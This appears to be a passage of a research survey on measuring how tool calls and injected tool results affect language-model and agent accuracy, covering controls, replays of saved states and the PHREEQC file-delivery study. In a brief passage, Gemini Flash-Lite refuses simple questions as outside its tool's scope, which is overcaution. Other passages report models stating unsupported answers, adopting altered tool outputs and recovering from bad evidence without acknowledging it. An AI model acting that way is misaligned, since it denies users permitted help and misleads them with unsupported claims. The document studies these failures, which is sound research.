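The call without its result is a partial no-information control. It keeps the hint that the call gives, but it is shorter than the full version because no text replaces the result. The filter also measures how well the model predicts an existing text, not whether it answers a question correctly.

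Later training methods use related comparisons. In *AdaVDR* (2026), a paper on agents that research questions about videos, a tool call counts as necessary only if the model can't recover the useful information without it. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) proposes rewarding calls after which the model is less uncertain about its next words. That measure is riskier without a control, because a model can become more confident without learning anything. When Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again and to change its answer only if sure it was wrong, the model gave its answers higher probability, but its accuracy fell slightly.

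### Three replies that differ by one byte

The experimenter can get a much closer match by writing the replies. *Why Didn't It Check?* (Bronder, 2026) studies cases where a model gave a definite answer without making a call that would have settled the question. It treats how often this happens as a separate question from whether new evidence corrects it.

In each task, the model sees a small table of five candidates and must decide whether exactly one qualifies. In one example, a candidate needs "YES" in three fields. Lucas has all three. Emma has two, and her third field is marked "NOT_SUPPLIED". Under the instructions, this means the value is unknown, not false, and the model may make one call to look it up. The model can answer either that Lucas is established as the only qualifying candidate or that no answer is established. A second family of tasks uses revised records, where the missing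 value belongs to the latest revision.

**Finding the unsupported claims.** Qwen3-32B gave 512 first responses, two for each of 256 prompts. It made the tool call in 469 of them, reached the output limit in 4, and answered without making the call in 39. In 33 of those 39, it named a candidate as established although the missing value could have changed the right answer. A separate program identified these cases by trying every permitted value in the empty field, so it did not need to know the hidden value. In the example, Qwen noted in its reasoning that a "YES" for Emma would make two candidates qualify, but it excluded her because the "YES" was unconfirmed, and answered Lucas.

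**Replaying them.** Bronder restarted each of the 33 conversations three times from the point where Qwen had given its answer, using the same random seed, and injected a reply to the call that Qwen had not made. The replies had the same format and length and differed only in a one-letter code. For Lucas and Emma, they were:

| Reply | Code | Meaning | Qwen's next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disqualifying evidence | B | Emma's field is "YES", so two candidates qualify | Not established |
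| Supporting evidence | A | Emma's field is "NO", so only Lucas qualifies | Lucas |
| No information | U | No value supplied | Lucas |

The other cases followed the same pattern. Qwen withdrew its claim in 33 of 33 cases after disqualifying evidence and in 0 of 33 after the reply with no information. It kept its answer in 33 of 33 after supporting evidence. The extra turn, the tool format and the reminder that a field was missing did not change its answer by themselves. Qwen kept its claim after the uninformative reply even though "not established" was still the only answer the evidence supported.

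If B had always meant the disqualifying value, Qwen might have learned to withdraw its claim whenever it saw a B. Bronder therefore rotated the meanings of A, B and C across prompts and listed them in the instructions. Qwen withdrew its claim in 14 of 14 cases when A carried the disqualifying value, 10 of 10 when B did and 9 of 9 when C did, so it must have used the list of meanings or something equivalent. The uninformative code was always U, so the rotation did not test whether Qwen treated that letter specially.

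Every table has two possible hidden values. Lucas is the right answer with one value but not the other, and the visible table is the same in both cases, so an unsupported answer is right in exactly one of them. If Bronder had scored only accuracy, the 33 guesses would have got 50% across both cases, and a reader might have mistaken them for partial knowledge. The guesses get 0% when they are scored on whether the evidence supports the answer.

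An earlier experiment in the study shows why the uninformative reply was necessary. Of 64 first responses, 21 contained unsupported claims, 10 of them wrong and 11 right by luck. When software supplied the missing evidence, Qwen corrected all 10 and kept the other 11. But this gave Qwen both evidence and an extra turn, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Bronder later gave Qwen an extra turn without evidence in the same 21 cases, and none of the answers changed.

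Bronder also gave the 512 tasks to Gemma 4, adapted to its prompt and tool-call format. Gemma made the tool call every time, so there were no unsupported claims to replay, and its correction rate is undefined (0 out of 0). Reporting the rate as zero would wrongly suggest that Gemma had ignored the evidence. Gemma ran with the sampling settings recommended for Qwen, and other settings might have produced some usable cases.

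The results support a narrow conclusion. The study has one author, two families of artificial tasks and usable cases from only one model, Qwen. Qwen's failure depended partly on chance, since 29 of the 31 prompts that caused it did so with only one of their two random seeds. The evidence also only led Qwen to withdraw claims. Bronder did not test whether a model that wrongly answered "not established" would adopt a definite answer once the evidence supported one.

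A replay often changes answers even when the evidence stays the same. AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, studied an agent that retrieves frames from a video, turns them into text and answers a question. When they replayed the process with scrambled frames, 63.9% of the answers changed, but 34.6% changed even with the original frames. The difference, about 29 percentage points, is the effect of removing the evidence. Bronder's uninformative replies were the same kind of control as the original frames. They changed no answers, which makes it much easier to attribute the 33 withdrawals to the information rather than the extra message.

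### The effect of having a tool available

To inject a tool result, the experimenter often has to list the tool among those available, and this can change the answer before any result arrives. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, measured this with 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects. One question in each pair needs the subject's tool, such as the current weather in Paris. The other is a simple question on the same subject that the tool can't answer, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. There were four conditions:

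1. The model gets the question that needs the tool, and the tool is available.
2. It gets the simple question without a tool.
3. It gets the simple question with the unnecessary tool available.
4. It gets the simple question with the tool available, after a conversation in which it used the tool to answer the other question.

The first condition checks that the model can use the tool. The difference between the second and third shows the effect of having an unnecessary tool available, and the difference between the third and fourth shows the effect of the earlier exchange. The table gives the share of simple questions answered correctly, except in the last column, which gives the share of trials in the third condition in which the model called the tool.

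| Model | No tool | Tool available | Tool available after earlier use | Calls in the third condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 39.0% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 56.0% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 63.2% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 94.4% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 65.2% | 76.0% |
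| All six | 98.2% | 63.5% | 69.5% | 24.6% |

Flash-Lite seldom made unnecessary calls, so they can't explain most of its fall. Without a tool, it correctly identified the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed. With a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. Llama, by contrast, called the tool in about three quarters of the trials, and those calls probably caused a larger share of its errors.

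The earlier exchange corrected some answers and made others wrong. The models had answered 2,945 of the 3,000 simple questions correctly without a tool, and 1,056 of those answers became wrong when the tool was available. After the earlier exchange, 410 of the 1,056 were right again, but 232 answers that had stayed right with the tool became wrong. In total, 642 answers changed, for a net gain of 178 correct answers. Some of these changes may be random, because Paturi and colleagues ran each question only once per condition.

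The researchers then added an instruction explaining that tools are optional and do not limit the model's general knowledge. With the tool available, this raised Llama's score on the simple questions by 45.6 points and Flash-Lite's by 41.0. But it also reduced GPT-OSS-20B's use of the tool on questions that needed it from 94.4% to 72.4%. These effects may differ in size for newer models or for agents with many tools, since the study gave each model one narrow tool at a time. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also one of the six models tested.

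In a test with injected results, the no-information control should list the same tools and contain the same invented call as the given-result condition. When the model makes its own call, a tool that returns nothing useful can serve a similar purpose, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's constant tools did. Without such a control, a useful result could look harmful. If listing a tool lowered a model's score by 76 points, as it did for Flash-Lite, and the injected result then raised it by 50, a comparison with the question alone would show a loss of 26 points.

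## Measuring what the calling procedure itself costs

A model may answer worse after making its own call than after receiving an injected result with the same text. To make the call, it has to follow instructions about tools, write a request in a fixed format and resume its work after the reply. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the harm these steps do, which they call the "tool-use tax", from the benefit of the tool's result. In their tests, three models solved far fewer school mathematics problems with a calculator than without one.

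### Seven versions of the same task

The questions came from two public benchmarks, with 500 arithmetic word problems from GSM8K and 357 questions from HotpotQA that require combining facts from several passages. In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model must find the total, which is 72.

Each question appeared once in its original form and four times with distracting sentences written by GPT-4o-mini. The distractors were general remarks about the topic, paraphrases of the facts, similar events involving other people, and vague claims such as "Some say the May sales might be about half." For the mathematics problems, the models had only a calculator. For HotpotQA, they could also search and read the passages and compare values.

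Zhang and colleagues ran seven conditions, some of which resemble those in "Choosing the conditions to compare". These are the percentages of mathematics problems solved:

| Condition | What the model has | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoT | No tool, and instructions to reason step by step | 85.44 | 91.40 | 90.72 |
| FCStyle | No tool, but a prompt in the function-calling style | 84.84 | 78.56 | 86.76 |
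| NoopTool | A calculator that returns nothing useful | 30.64 | 50.92 | 48.84 |
| Full | A working calculator | 52.08 | 75.76 | 76.60 |
| Max1Turn | A working calculator, with all calls in one turn | 47.72 | 75.88 | 72.88 |
| OracleCalc | A calculator that always returns the right final answer | 89.20 | 93.40 | 82.24 |
| OracleEvidence | A working calculator and no distractors | 52.48 | 79.72 | 76.00 |

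### Splitting the loss into three parts

The first four conditions form a chain in which each step adds one component. Writing Acc for accuracy, the total effect of the tool is:

Acc(Full) − Acc(CoT) = Δcmp + Δfrc + Δsty

Δsty is the effect of the prompt style, Δfrc the effect of the calling procedure and Δcmp the effect of real computation. For Qwen3-4B on the mathematics problems:

Δsty = 84.84 − 85.44 = −0.60

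Δfrc = 30.64 − 84.84 = −54.20

Δcmp = 52.08 − 30.64 = +21.44

The three add up to −33.36. On this reading, the calling procedure lowered Qwen3-4B's score by 54 points, and the calculator's output raised it by only 21. The pattern is the same for the other two models, with a Δfrc of −27.64 for Qwen3-32B and −37.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. The prompt style alone also lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 12.84 points.

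On HotpotQA, the total loss was only 0.62 to 2.47 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one disrupted step ruins a chain of arithmetic, while a model answering a factual question can recover by using partial evidence or its memory.

Having the calculator lowered scores more on the original mathematics problems than on the versions with distractors, although the paper presents the result as a weakness of tool use when the input contains distractors. Qwen3-4B lost 39.80 points on the original problems and an average of 31.75 on the versions with distractors. The losses were 16.40 and 15.45 for Qwen3-32B, and 17.80 and 13.20 for GPT-4.1-mini. Removing the distractors in the OracleEvidence condition also changed the tool scores by less than 4 points. The distractors were therefore not the main cause of the large loss.

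### What a useless tool measures

Δfrc isolates the effect of the calling procedure only if the useless reply does no harm of its own. That is doubtful here, because the tool prompt tells the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and "do NOT compute in your head". A model that obeyed this instruction and got a useless reply could not solve the problem. Part of the 54-point drop may therefore come from following the instructions.

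The wording of an uninformative reply also matters, as the previous section showed, but the paper describes this reply only as a "no-op stub". The prompt doesn't tell the model what to do if the calculator fails. This omission is common. Sethi and colleagues found no such instruction in the standard prompts of any of the nine agent frameworks they checked.

An empty tool result can make a model abandon an answer it already has. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes cases in which a tool returned nothing and the model replaced a correct answer from memory with "insufficient information".

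If the stub returned a number, the effect could be larger still. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) let 14 models run code to solve 300 arithmetic problems. They altered the returned numbers, usually by between 1% and 100%, and reversed the sign in half of the problems. On problems the models could solve without the tool, the models gave the altered number as their answer an average of 33.5% of the time. The rate ranged from 4.7% for Muse Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano, so some newer models still have this weakness, though others largely avoid it.

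Yang and colleagues found that, across six models, wrong outputs were adopted 40.2% of the time when they came from the code tool and 1.8% of the time when the user supplied them. The two versions also differed in whether a tool was available and in the number of turns, so the gap is not purely an effect of the label. For web search, the two rates were similar, at 75.4% and 77.4%. Models may be especially likely to stop checking their own work when a tool does the arithmetic, and arithmetic is where Zhang and colleagues found the large loss.

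The HotpotQA results also suggest that the useless reply did more damage than the act of calling. There, the models still had the passages in context when the tools returned nothing, and Δfrc was only −1.91 for Qwen3-32B and −0.78 for GPT-4.1-mini. It was −14.23 for Qwen3-4B, so the smallest model may have had trouble with the procedure itself.

Even the total loss of 33.36 points, which does not depend on the useless tool, may come partly from less written reasoning. The no-tool prompt requires the model to write out its reasoning before its answer, while the tool prompt calls for the answer first and a brief explanation afterwards. A tool prompt that allowed the same reasoning might avoid that part of the loss.

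Zhang and colleagues tested a repair whose results fit this explanation. When the model tried to give its final answer, a small classifier called G-STEP could send it back for another tool step, with an instruction to check that it had completed every calculation. On a held-out half of the problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.64% to 69.12%. Asking the model to reason in words before it calculated again raised the score to 74.88%, compared with 82.64% with no tool. The model was still calling a calculator, so most of the original loss could be avoided without removing the tool. The repair recovered only 23% of the gap for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini, the other two models.

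### The order of the steps

The split also depends on the order in which the experimenter adds the components. Zhang and colleagues added the calling procedure before the real results, so they measured the procedure's negative effect when it brought no benefit.

The reverse order would add the results first, for example by copying the outputs of the model's calculations into the prompt as plain text. Suppose this raised Qwen3-4B's score from its FCStyle score of 84.84% to 88%. The results would then raise the score by 3.16 points without the calling procedure and by 21.44 with it. The procedure would lower the score by 54.20 points without the results and by 35.92 with them. Both orders give the same total loss of 32.76 points, and neither is more correct.

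*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) describes a standard solution to a similar problem in forecasting, the Shapley value. It averages each component's contribution over every order in which the components could be added. In the example, the calling procedure would lower the score by 45.06 points and the results would raise it by 12.30. With three components, the full calculation needs scores for eight combinations, twice as many as the chain provides. Some combinations may be hard to build, but results without the calling procedure are easy to test by supplying them directly. Averaging removes the dependence on order but doesn't correct for a misleading stub or a prompt that discourages reasoning.

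### A calculator that always returns the right answer

In the OracleCalc condition, the calculator ignored the model's expression and returned the correct final answer to the problem. The model still had to make the call, so the result was substituted, not injected. If the model could simply report the number, it should score close to 100%.

GPT-4.1-mini scored 82.24%, 8.48 points below its score without a tool. The two Qwen models did better than they had without a tool, but Qwen3-4B still missed 10.8% of the problems and Qwen3-32B missed 6.6%.

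Zhang and colleagues sorted the Qwen models' errors into types. With the working calculator, the most common type was under-computation, where the model made too few successful calculations to reach the answer. It accounted for 58.4% of Qwen3-4B's errors and 69.8% of Qwen3-32B's. Integration failure, where the last tool output was right but the final answer was wrong, accounted for only 0.9% and 2.8%.

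With the oracle calculator, under-computation disappeared, and integration failure made up 65.6% of Qwen3-4B's remaining errors and 73.9% of Qwen3-32B's. Nearly all the rest were "evidence drift", in which the model relied on the wrong sentences. The classification counts errors that fit both categories as evidence drift, so many of the evidence drift cases probably also involved a correct result that the model failed to report.

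The oracle's replies may have confused the models, so this may not be a pure failure of exploitation. Suppose a model working on Natalia's clips first calculates her May sales by calling the calculator with 48 / 2. The oracle returns 72, the answer to the whole problem. The model asked for the May sales, so it could reasonably take 72 to be that number, add the 48 from April and answer 120.

GPT-4.1-mini's results fit this explanation. When the distractors were paraphrases, it averaged 2.15 calls per problem and scored 76.40% with the oracle. On the other four versions, it averaged 1.19 to 1.27 calls and scored 82.60% to 85.40%. More calls probably mean more intermediate steps for which the final answer is the wrong reply, but paraphrases could also make the problems harder in other ways.

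An injected result avoids the mismatch because the experimenter can write a call that fits the result, such as 48 + 48 / 2. If GPT-4.1-mini then answered nearly every problem correctly, the errors with the oracle calculator would have come from making the calls or from the mismatched replies. If it still scored about 82%, it would have trouble using or reporting a correct result.

### Help with questions the model can already answer

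Zhang and colleagues also argue that the calculator's benefit did not make up for the loss because of capability overlap, meaning that the calculator mostly helped on problems the model could already solve.

A problem counts as tool-aided if the model solved it with the working tool but not with the useless one. Qwen3-4B had 673 such problems in mathematics and solved 603 of them with no tool, an overlap of 89.6%. The overlap was 94.0% for Qwen3-32B and 95.4% for GPT-4.1-mini.

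These percentages are less striking given the models' scores without a tool. Qwen3-4B solved 85.44% of all the problems that way, so a random selection of problems would have an overlap of about 85%. The figures for the other two models are 91.40% and 90.72%. The definition also counts a problem as tool-aided when the useless reply caused the model to miss a problem it would otherwise have solved, and the real output only avoided that error.

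Without tools, GPT-4.1-mini answered 87.06% of HotpotQA questions but only 56.1% of the tool-aided ones. For Qwen3-32B, the figures were 84.15% and 67.2%. The tools seem to have helped these models more on questions that were hard to answer alone, though there were only 57 tool-aided cases for GPT-4.1-mini and 58 for Qwen3-32B.

Other tasks have much less overlap. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two Qwen3 thinking models on a long series of reasoning steps. Once the software stopped running their code, they predicted the next step correctly at most 0.4% of the time, even with extra attempts. The drop in score on such a task mostly measures the lost computation. *TIDE-Bench* (2026) compared models with and without tools on several benchmarks. Tools gave the largest average gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The gain was limited on HotpotQA,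 although tools added more text there than on any other benchmark.

Difficulty also matters within a task. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* used prompts to discourage tool calls and calculated how much accuracy was lost for each call avoided. Qwen3-4B-Instruct lost 17.3 points per avoided call on easy tasks and 42.4 on hard ones.

Accuracy may also miss harm to a model's reasoning, which matters if the system is meant to produce sound arguments. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) gave models a code tool for 1,679 competition mathematics problems on which code helps but is not enough. The tool raised final accuracy by up to 19.3 points but made the reasoning worse, and in side-by-side comparisons the versions without tools won up to 41.5% more often.

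### Sorting calls by their outcome

In *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, two agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop a picture or do a calculation. They ran each agent on 15 benchmarks covering photographs, text in images, charts and mathematics, both normally and with a prompt that forbade code, and compared the two answers to each question.

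The table gives their results for problems where the agent called a tool. The last three columns give the same split for all the mathematics problems in the study by Zhang and colleagues, calculated from their scores and error counts.

| Outcome | DeepEyesV2 | Thyme | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right with and without tools | 52.3% | 71.3% | 47.4% | 73.0% | 74.4% |
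| Wrong with and without tools | 29.0% | 20.3% | 9.9% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| Right only with tools | 9.3% | 4.5% | 4.7% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Right only without tools | 9.4% | 4.0% | 38.0% | 18.4% | 16.3% |

The gains and losses almost cancel out for the image agents, but for the calculator the losses are about seven or eight times the gains. The share of problems that the models solved only with tools is small in every column, so the main difference between the studies is how often tool use turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Some of the answers in the last two rows would have changed between any two runs, as the repeated trials in the previous section showed.

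*ToolGate* (2026) made a similar comparison within a single run. It asked an agent to choose an answer immediately before and after each call. Of the calls, 11.8% changed a wrong choice to a right one, 9.9% did the opposite, and 78.3% changed nothing. This method measures only a call's immediate effect, so it misses the benefit of finding a fact the agent needs three steps later.

Guo and colleagues also found that 93.2% of the problems DeepEyesV2 solved with tools available could also be solved by the same agent without tools or by a related model trained without them. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. But Thyme called a tool on only 804 problems, compared with 28,144 for DeepEyesV2 on the same benchmarks. Most of the problems behind Thyme's 96.0% therefore involved no tool use, so the figure is weak evidence of whether its tools helped.

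Comparing only the questions where the model made a call creates a different problem, because the model chose those questions and they may be unusual. *OpenVLHarness* (2026), a study of about 123,000 runs by five models, including three from the GPT-6 family, checks for this by comparing accuracy with and without tools, first on the questions where the model used a particular tool and then on those where it didn't. If the gain is the same in both groups, that tool alone does not explain it.

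In two further conditions, Guo and colleagues edited recorded runs to separate the call from its result. One kept the agent's call but replaced the result with an empty placeholder. The other kept the result but deleted the call. These are DeepEyesV2's scores on three of the benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No tools | Call only | Call and result | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 83.3 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 80.2 |
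| MathVerse (mathematics) | 48.6 | 48.0 | 52.2 | 40.2 |
| WeMath (mathematics) | 43.1 | 36.2 | 37.8 | 29.9 |

If we read the first three columns as a chain like that of Zhang and colleagues, the calling procedure raised the score by 3.8 points on ChartQA and lowered it by 0.6 on MathVerse and 6.9 on WeMath. The tool results then added 1.0, 4.2 and 1.6 points, respectively. The procedure can evidently help as well as hurt. It may help because writing code makes the agent set out its calculation.

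The agent did worst on all three benchmarks when it had the result without the call. Deleting the call removes the code the agent wrote and leaves a number or image with no explanation of where it came from. An experimenter who injects a bare result could cause the same drop in performance and mistake it for an inability to use information. This is another reason to include a matching call.

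## Injecting results partway through a long task

An agent on a long task may make dozens of tool calls, and each call depends on what the earlier ones returned. Suppose an experimenter runs such a task twice, with a good search result at step 5 in one run and a poor one in the other. The agent may have searched for different things by step 3, so by step 5 the two runs may differ in their histories, their files and the number of steps left. A difference in the final answers could come from any of these rather than from the search result.

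The remedy is to start both runs from the same saved state, including the agent's full context and everything its tools act on, such as files and databases. The replays of unsupported claims described earlier also started from a saved state, but each produced only one more answer. In a long task, the agent keeps making tool calls, which makes the state harder to restore and the scores harder to interpret.

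### The replay procedure

1. Record a complete run, with every message, tool call, result and file.
2. Choose one tool result and restore the state just before the agent received it.
3. Make two copies of that state. Give one the original result and the other the changed result, and alter nothing else.
4. Let the agent continue several times from each copy, with the same instructions, tools and remaining steps.
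5. Compare the outcomes for each saved state, then average over the states.

The change to a tool result can be very small. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one of the ten documents in a search result and replays the run from that step, so the original and replayed runs are identical up to the deletion.

The copy with the original result is the control, like the original frames in AlHamidi and colleagues' video study. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a model could make another agent's failed run succeed by replacing one action. Each run was continued five times with the new action and five times with the original, and the model was credited only with the difference in success rates.

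As with single questions, a small average change can result from larger changes in both directions. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made an agent's observation outdated or missing while leaving its environment unchanged, then compared runs with and without a fresh look at the environment. They counted the failures that the fresh look turned into successes separately from the successes it turned into failures. In 100 tasks, a gain of 3 percentage points could come from 3 new successes and no new failures, or from 20 new successes and 17 new failures.

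### Restoring the state

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes a strict way to restore a coding agent's state. The software starts a fresh copy of the task's environment and repeats the recorded commands in order. After each command, it compares the output and the set of changed files with the recording and discards the run at the first mismatch.

Restored copies need to be compared with the original run as well as with one another. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) used a fixed script in place of the language model and saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random. Five restored copies of each state behaved identically to one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they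 failed 20% of the time. The saved data had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls would fail. Saving that position removed every difference. The final outcomes had matched even before this fix, so a check of final scores would have missed the problem.

A model that runs on a provider's servers may also give different replies to the same input, and the experimenter can't prevent this. The experimenter then has to sample several continuations from each state instead of replaying the run exactly.

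The changed result must also fit the state of the environment. This matters most when the tool does something, such as sending an email, rather than looking something up. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents just after they had changed a database in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. They varied whether the tool result reported success or failure, and separately whether the database contained the change. These are the shares of tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed:

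| Tool result | Change absent from the database | Change present |
|---|---|---|
| Reports success | 28% | 49% |
| Reports failure | 45% | 38% |

The true result was better in both columns. An experimenter who edited only the result's text could conclude that a report of success helps or that it harms, depending on the state of the database. The table doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of truth, because only the failure message stated explicitly that no data had changed.

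### One simulation, delivered in two ways

*Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed replay of this kind, which changed how a result reached the agent but not the result's content. Agents answered questions using PHREEQC, a program that simulates the chemistry of water and the minerals and gases in contact with it. PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so the researchers could check exactly what each agent had computed.

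The questions came from an earlier benchmark, *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (Zhang, Qomi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers re-ran all 200 and kept the 158 whose answer matched exactly one of the four options. In numeric questions, the wrong options typically differ from the right one only in the last digit, so an agent has to compute the value rather than estimate it.

Each simulation produces a report that can exceed 800,000 characters. In one condition, the software put the report directly into the agent's context, cutting the middle if the report was longer than 100,000 characters. In the other, the software saved the report to a file and gave the agent a table of contents with line numbers, and the agent had to choose which parts to open. Many commercial systems now save long results to files because this uses fewer tokens.

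To find where answers went wrong, the researchers re-ran all 11,007 simulations that the agents had written and searched every tool result the agents had received. For the 137 numeric questions, this gave three rates, shown here for GPT-5.2:

| Stage | What it measures | Report in context | Report in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | One of the agent's simulations printed the right value | 65.0% | 62.5% |
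| Exposure | The value reached the agent's context, if a simulation had printed it | 96.6% | 90.7% |
| Closure | The agent chose the right option, if it had received the value | 95.3% | 82.4% |

Multiplying the rates gives the share of questions on which the agent computed the value, received it and answered with it:

Report in context: 0.650 × 0.966 × 0.953 ≈ 0.60

Report in a file: 0.625 × 0.907 × 0.824 ≈ 0.47

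If only closure had changed, the first product would have fallen to 0.52, so closure accounts for about 8 of the 13 points lost. Accuracy also includes answers that were right even though the agent never received the value, such as a lucky choice of the nearest option. When those answers are included, GPT-5.2's accuracy on the numeric questions fell by 11.4 points.

Build counts as invocation because the agent has to write the right simulation, and closure counts as exploitation. Exposure also counts as invocation here, though it resembles exploitation, because a result saved to a file isn't in the context until the agent makes another call to read it. An agent that saves a result to a file can therefore still fail at invocation after its first call has succeeded.

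### Replaying 131 saved states

The three rates come from separate runs, in which GPT-5.2 wrote different simulations. The prompt also discouraged extra file reading in the first condition and required it in the second. The replay removed both differences.

Zhang and colleagues cut off each of GPT-5.2's recorded runs with the report in context at the first successful simulation, before the agent received the result. This was possible for 131 of the 137 numeric questions. They rebuilt the files by repeating the agent's earlier steps, including its failed simulations, then continued each run three times with the report in context and three times with the table of contents. Both versions had the same prompt, files and remaining steps. The agent could read files and submit an answer, but not run another simulation.

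| Repeat | Correct with report in context | Correct with report in a file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 of 131 | 81 of 131 |
| 2 | 93 of 131 | 79 of 131 |
| 3 | 95 of 131 | 83 of 131 |
| All | 280 of 393 (71.2%) | 243 of 393 (61.8%) |

File delivery lowered the score by 9.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 14.5). The comparison of complete runs had shown a similar loss for GPT-5.2, 7.9 points over all 158 questions, but that loss was no longer statistically significant after correction for testing five models.

 

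The length of the reports did not cause the loss. Accuracy fell from 75.4% to 65.2% on the 115 reports that fitted in the context uncut, and from 93.7% to 83.7% on the 84 questions whose saved report contained the right value.

Those 84 questions account for about 25 of the 37 lost answers. The other 12 or so came from the 47 questions whose report did not contain the right value, where a correct answer was probably a guess or a nearest match. A replay that stops at the first successful simulation includes many such cases because it removes the agent's usual chance to correct its input. To measure exploitation alone, an experimenter should report the questions with sufficient evidence separately.

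GPT-5.2 had requested the simulation, so this was not an injected result by the definitions used here. But the experimenter could use the same saved states to test injection, by adding a correct report that the agent had not requested and comparing the continuations in the same way.

### Why agents chose the wrong number

PHREEQC can write selected quantities to a second file if the agent requests them. GPT-5.2 nearly always requested them, whichever way the report arrived. The second file contains the same values as the report but with more digits, and the agents often read it instead.

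In one question, the agent had to find the pH after a reaction step, and the options included 2.750 and 2.751. The report contained the right answer, 2.751, and the agent's own file contained 2.75065. When the report was in a file, GPT-5.1 read only its own file, cut off the last two digits and chose 2.750. Another answer stated that 2.75065 "rounds to 2.750".

When the report was in a file, GPT-5.2 did not open it in 60.3% of runs, GPT-5.1 in 53.0%, GPT-5.4 in 41.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 10.5%. Some of the values the models received matched the right option if rounded but a wrong one if truncated. GPT-5.2 chose the wrong option in 26 of 35 such cases, GPT-5.1 in 19 of 27, GPT-5.4 in 15 of 31 and Sonnet in 1 of 35. In all 60 cases where a GPT model chose the wrong option, the number came from the agent's own file.

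The researchers then tested two additions to the instructions. One explained how to round and told the agent not to cut off digits. The other named the report as the authoritative source and told the agent to copy the value exactly as printed.

| Model and instruction | Never opened the report | Chose the cut-off value | Closure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no addition | 57.0% | 11 of 15 | 83.5% | 63.3% |
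| GPT-5.2, how to round | 55.1% | 17 of 25 | 81.5% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.2, which file to use | 0.0% | no cases | 98.8% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.1, no addition | 48.7% | 3 of 5 | 89.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.1, how to round | 45.9% | 14 of 19 | 81.8% | 56.6% |
| GPT-5.1, which file to use | 1.6% | no cases | 99.2% | 61.7% |

The advice on rounding failed because the agents kept reading the longer numbers and truncating them. Naming the report worked because its values already had the same number of digits as the options, so the agents didn't need to round. Putting reports of up to 100,000 characters in the context, with no new instruction, also restored closure to about its original level.

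The later study suggests that weaker models often didn't try to navigate the report when it was delivered as a file. Among 30 losses that the researchers read by hand, an agent had opened the wrong section only once. In the earlier benchmark paper, Zhang, Qomi and colleagues had found that file delivery lowered the scores of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 but not of stronger models, and had concluded that the weaker models could not navigate the report reliably.

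The problem can also fail to show in the final score. GPT-5.4 showed no clear loss from file delivery because it wrote better simulations in those runs, which offset its losses in exposure and closure. Naming the report raised the model's accuracy from 73.4% to 81.6%.

The replay covered only GPT-5.2, and the GPT models ran without a setting for extra reasoning, so newer models may round more reliably. The loss of accuracy also depends on the answer options differing in the last digit. When GPT-5.4 had to write the number itself, it still skipped the report on 97 of 145 questions. However, the grading allowed a small margin, and its accuracy was similar on the questions where it read the report and those where it didn't.

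### One wrong result in a successful run

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* (2026) uses replay to test whether agents recover from bad evidence. The experimenters started with successful runs in which agents alternated between reasoning and tool calls to answer HotpotQA's multi-passage questions. In each run, the experimenters replaced one tool result on which the answer depended, then let the agent continue with tools that worked normally.

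The experiment included 3,175 altered runs with three models and six types of replacement. In 87.5% of the judged runs, the agent still reached the right answer. In 54.8%, it did so without ever acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong, so only about a third of the judged runs had both a right answer and an explicit correction. GPT-4.1 recovered 94% to 98% of the time and Llama-3.3-70B 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed missing or plainly irrelevant evidence but usually missed evidence that was wrong but fluently written.

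An agent that recovers silently may have recognised the error without mentioning it, found the right fact in a later search, or known the answer from memory. Starting with successful runs also makes recovery more likely, because it selects questions that the model can answer. But some of the 12.5% that failed might have failed even with the original result, so the fair comparison is with continuations that keep that result.

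### What later honest calls change

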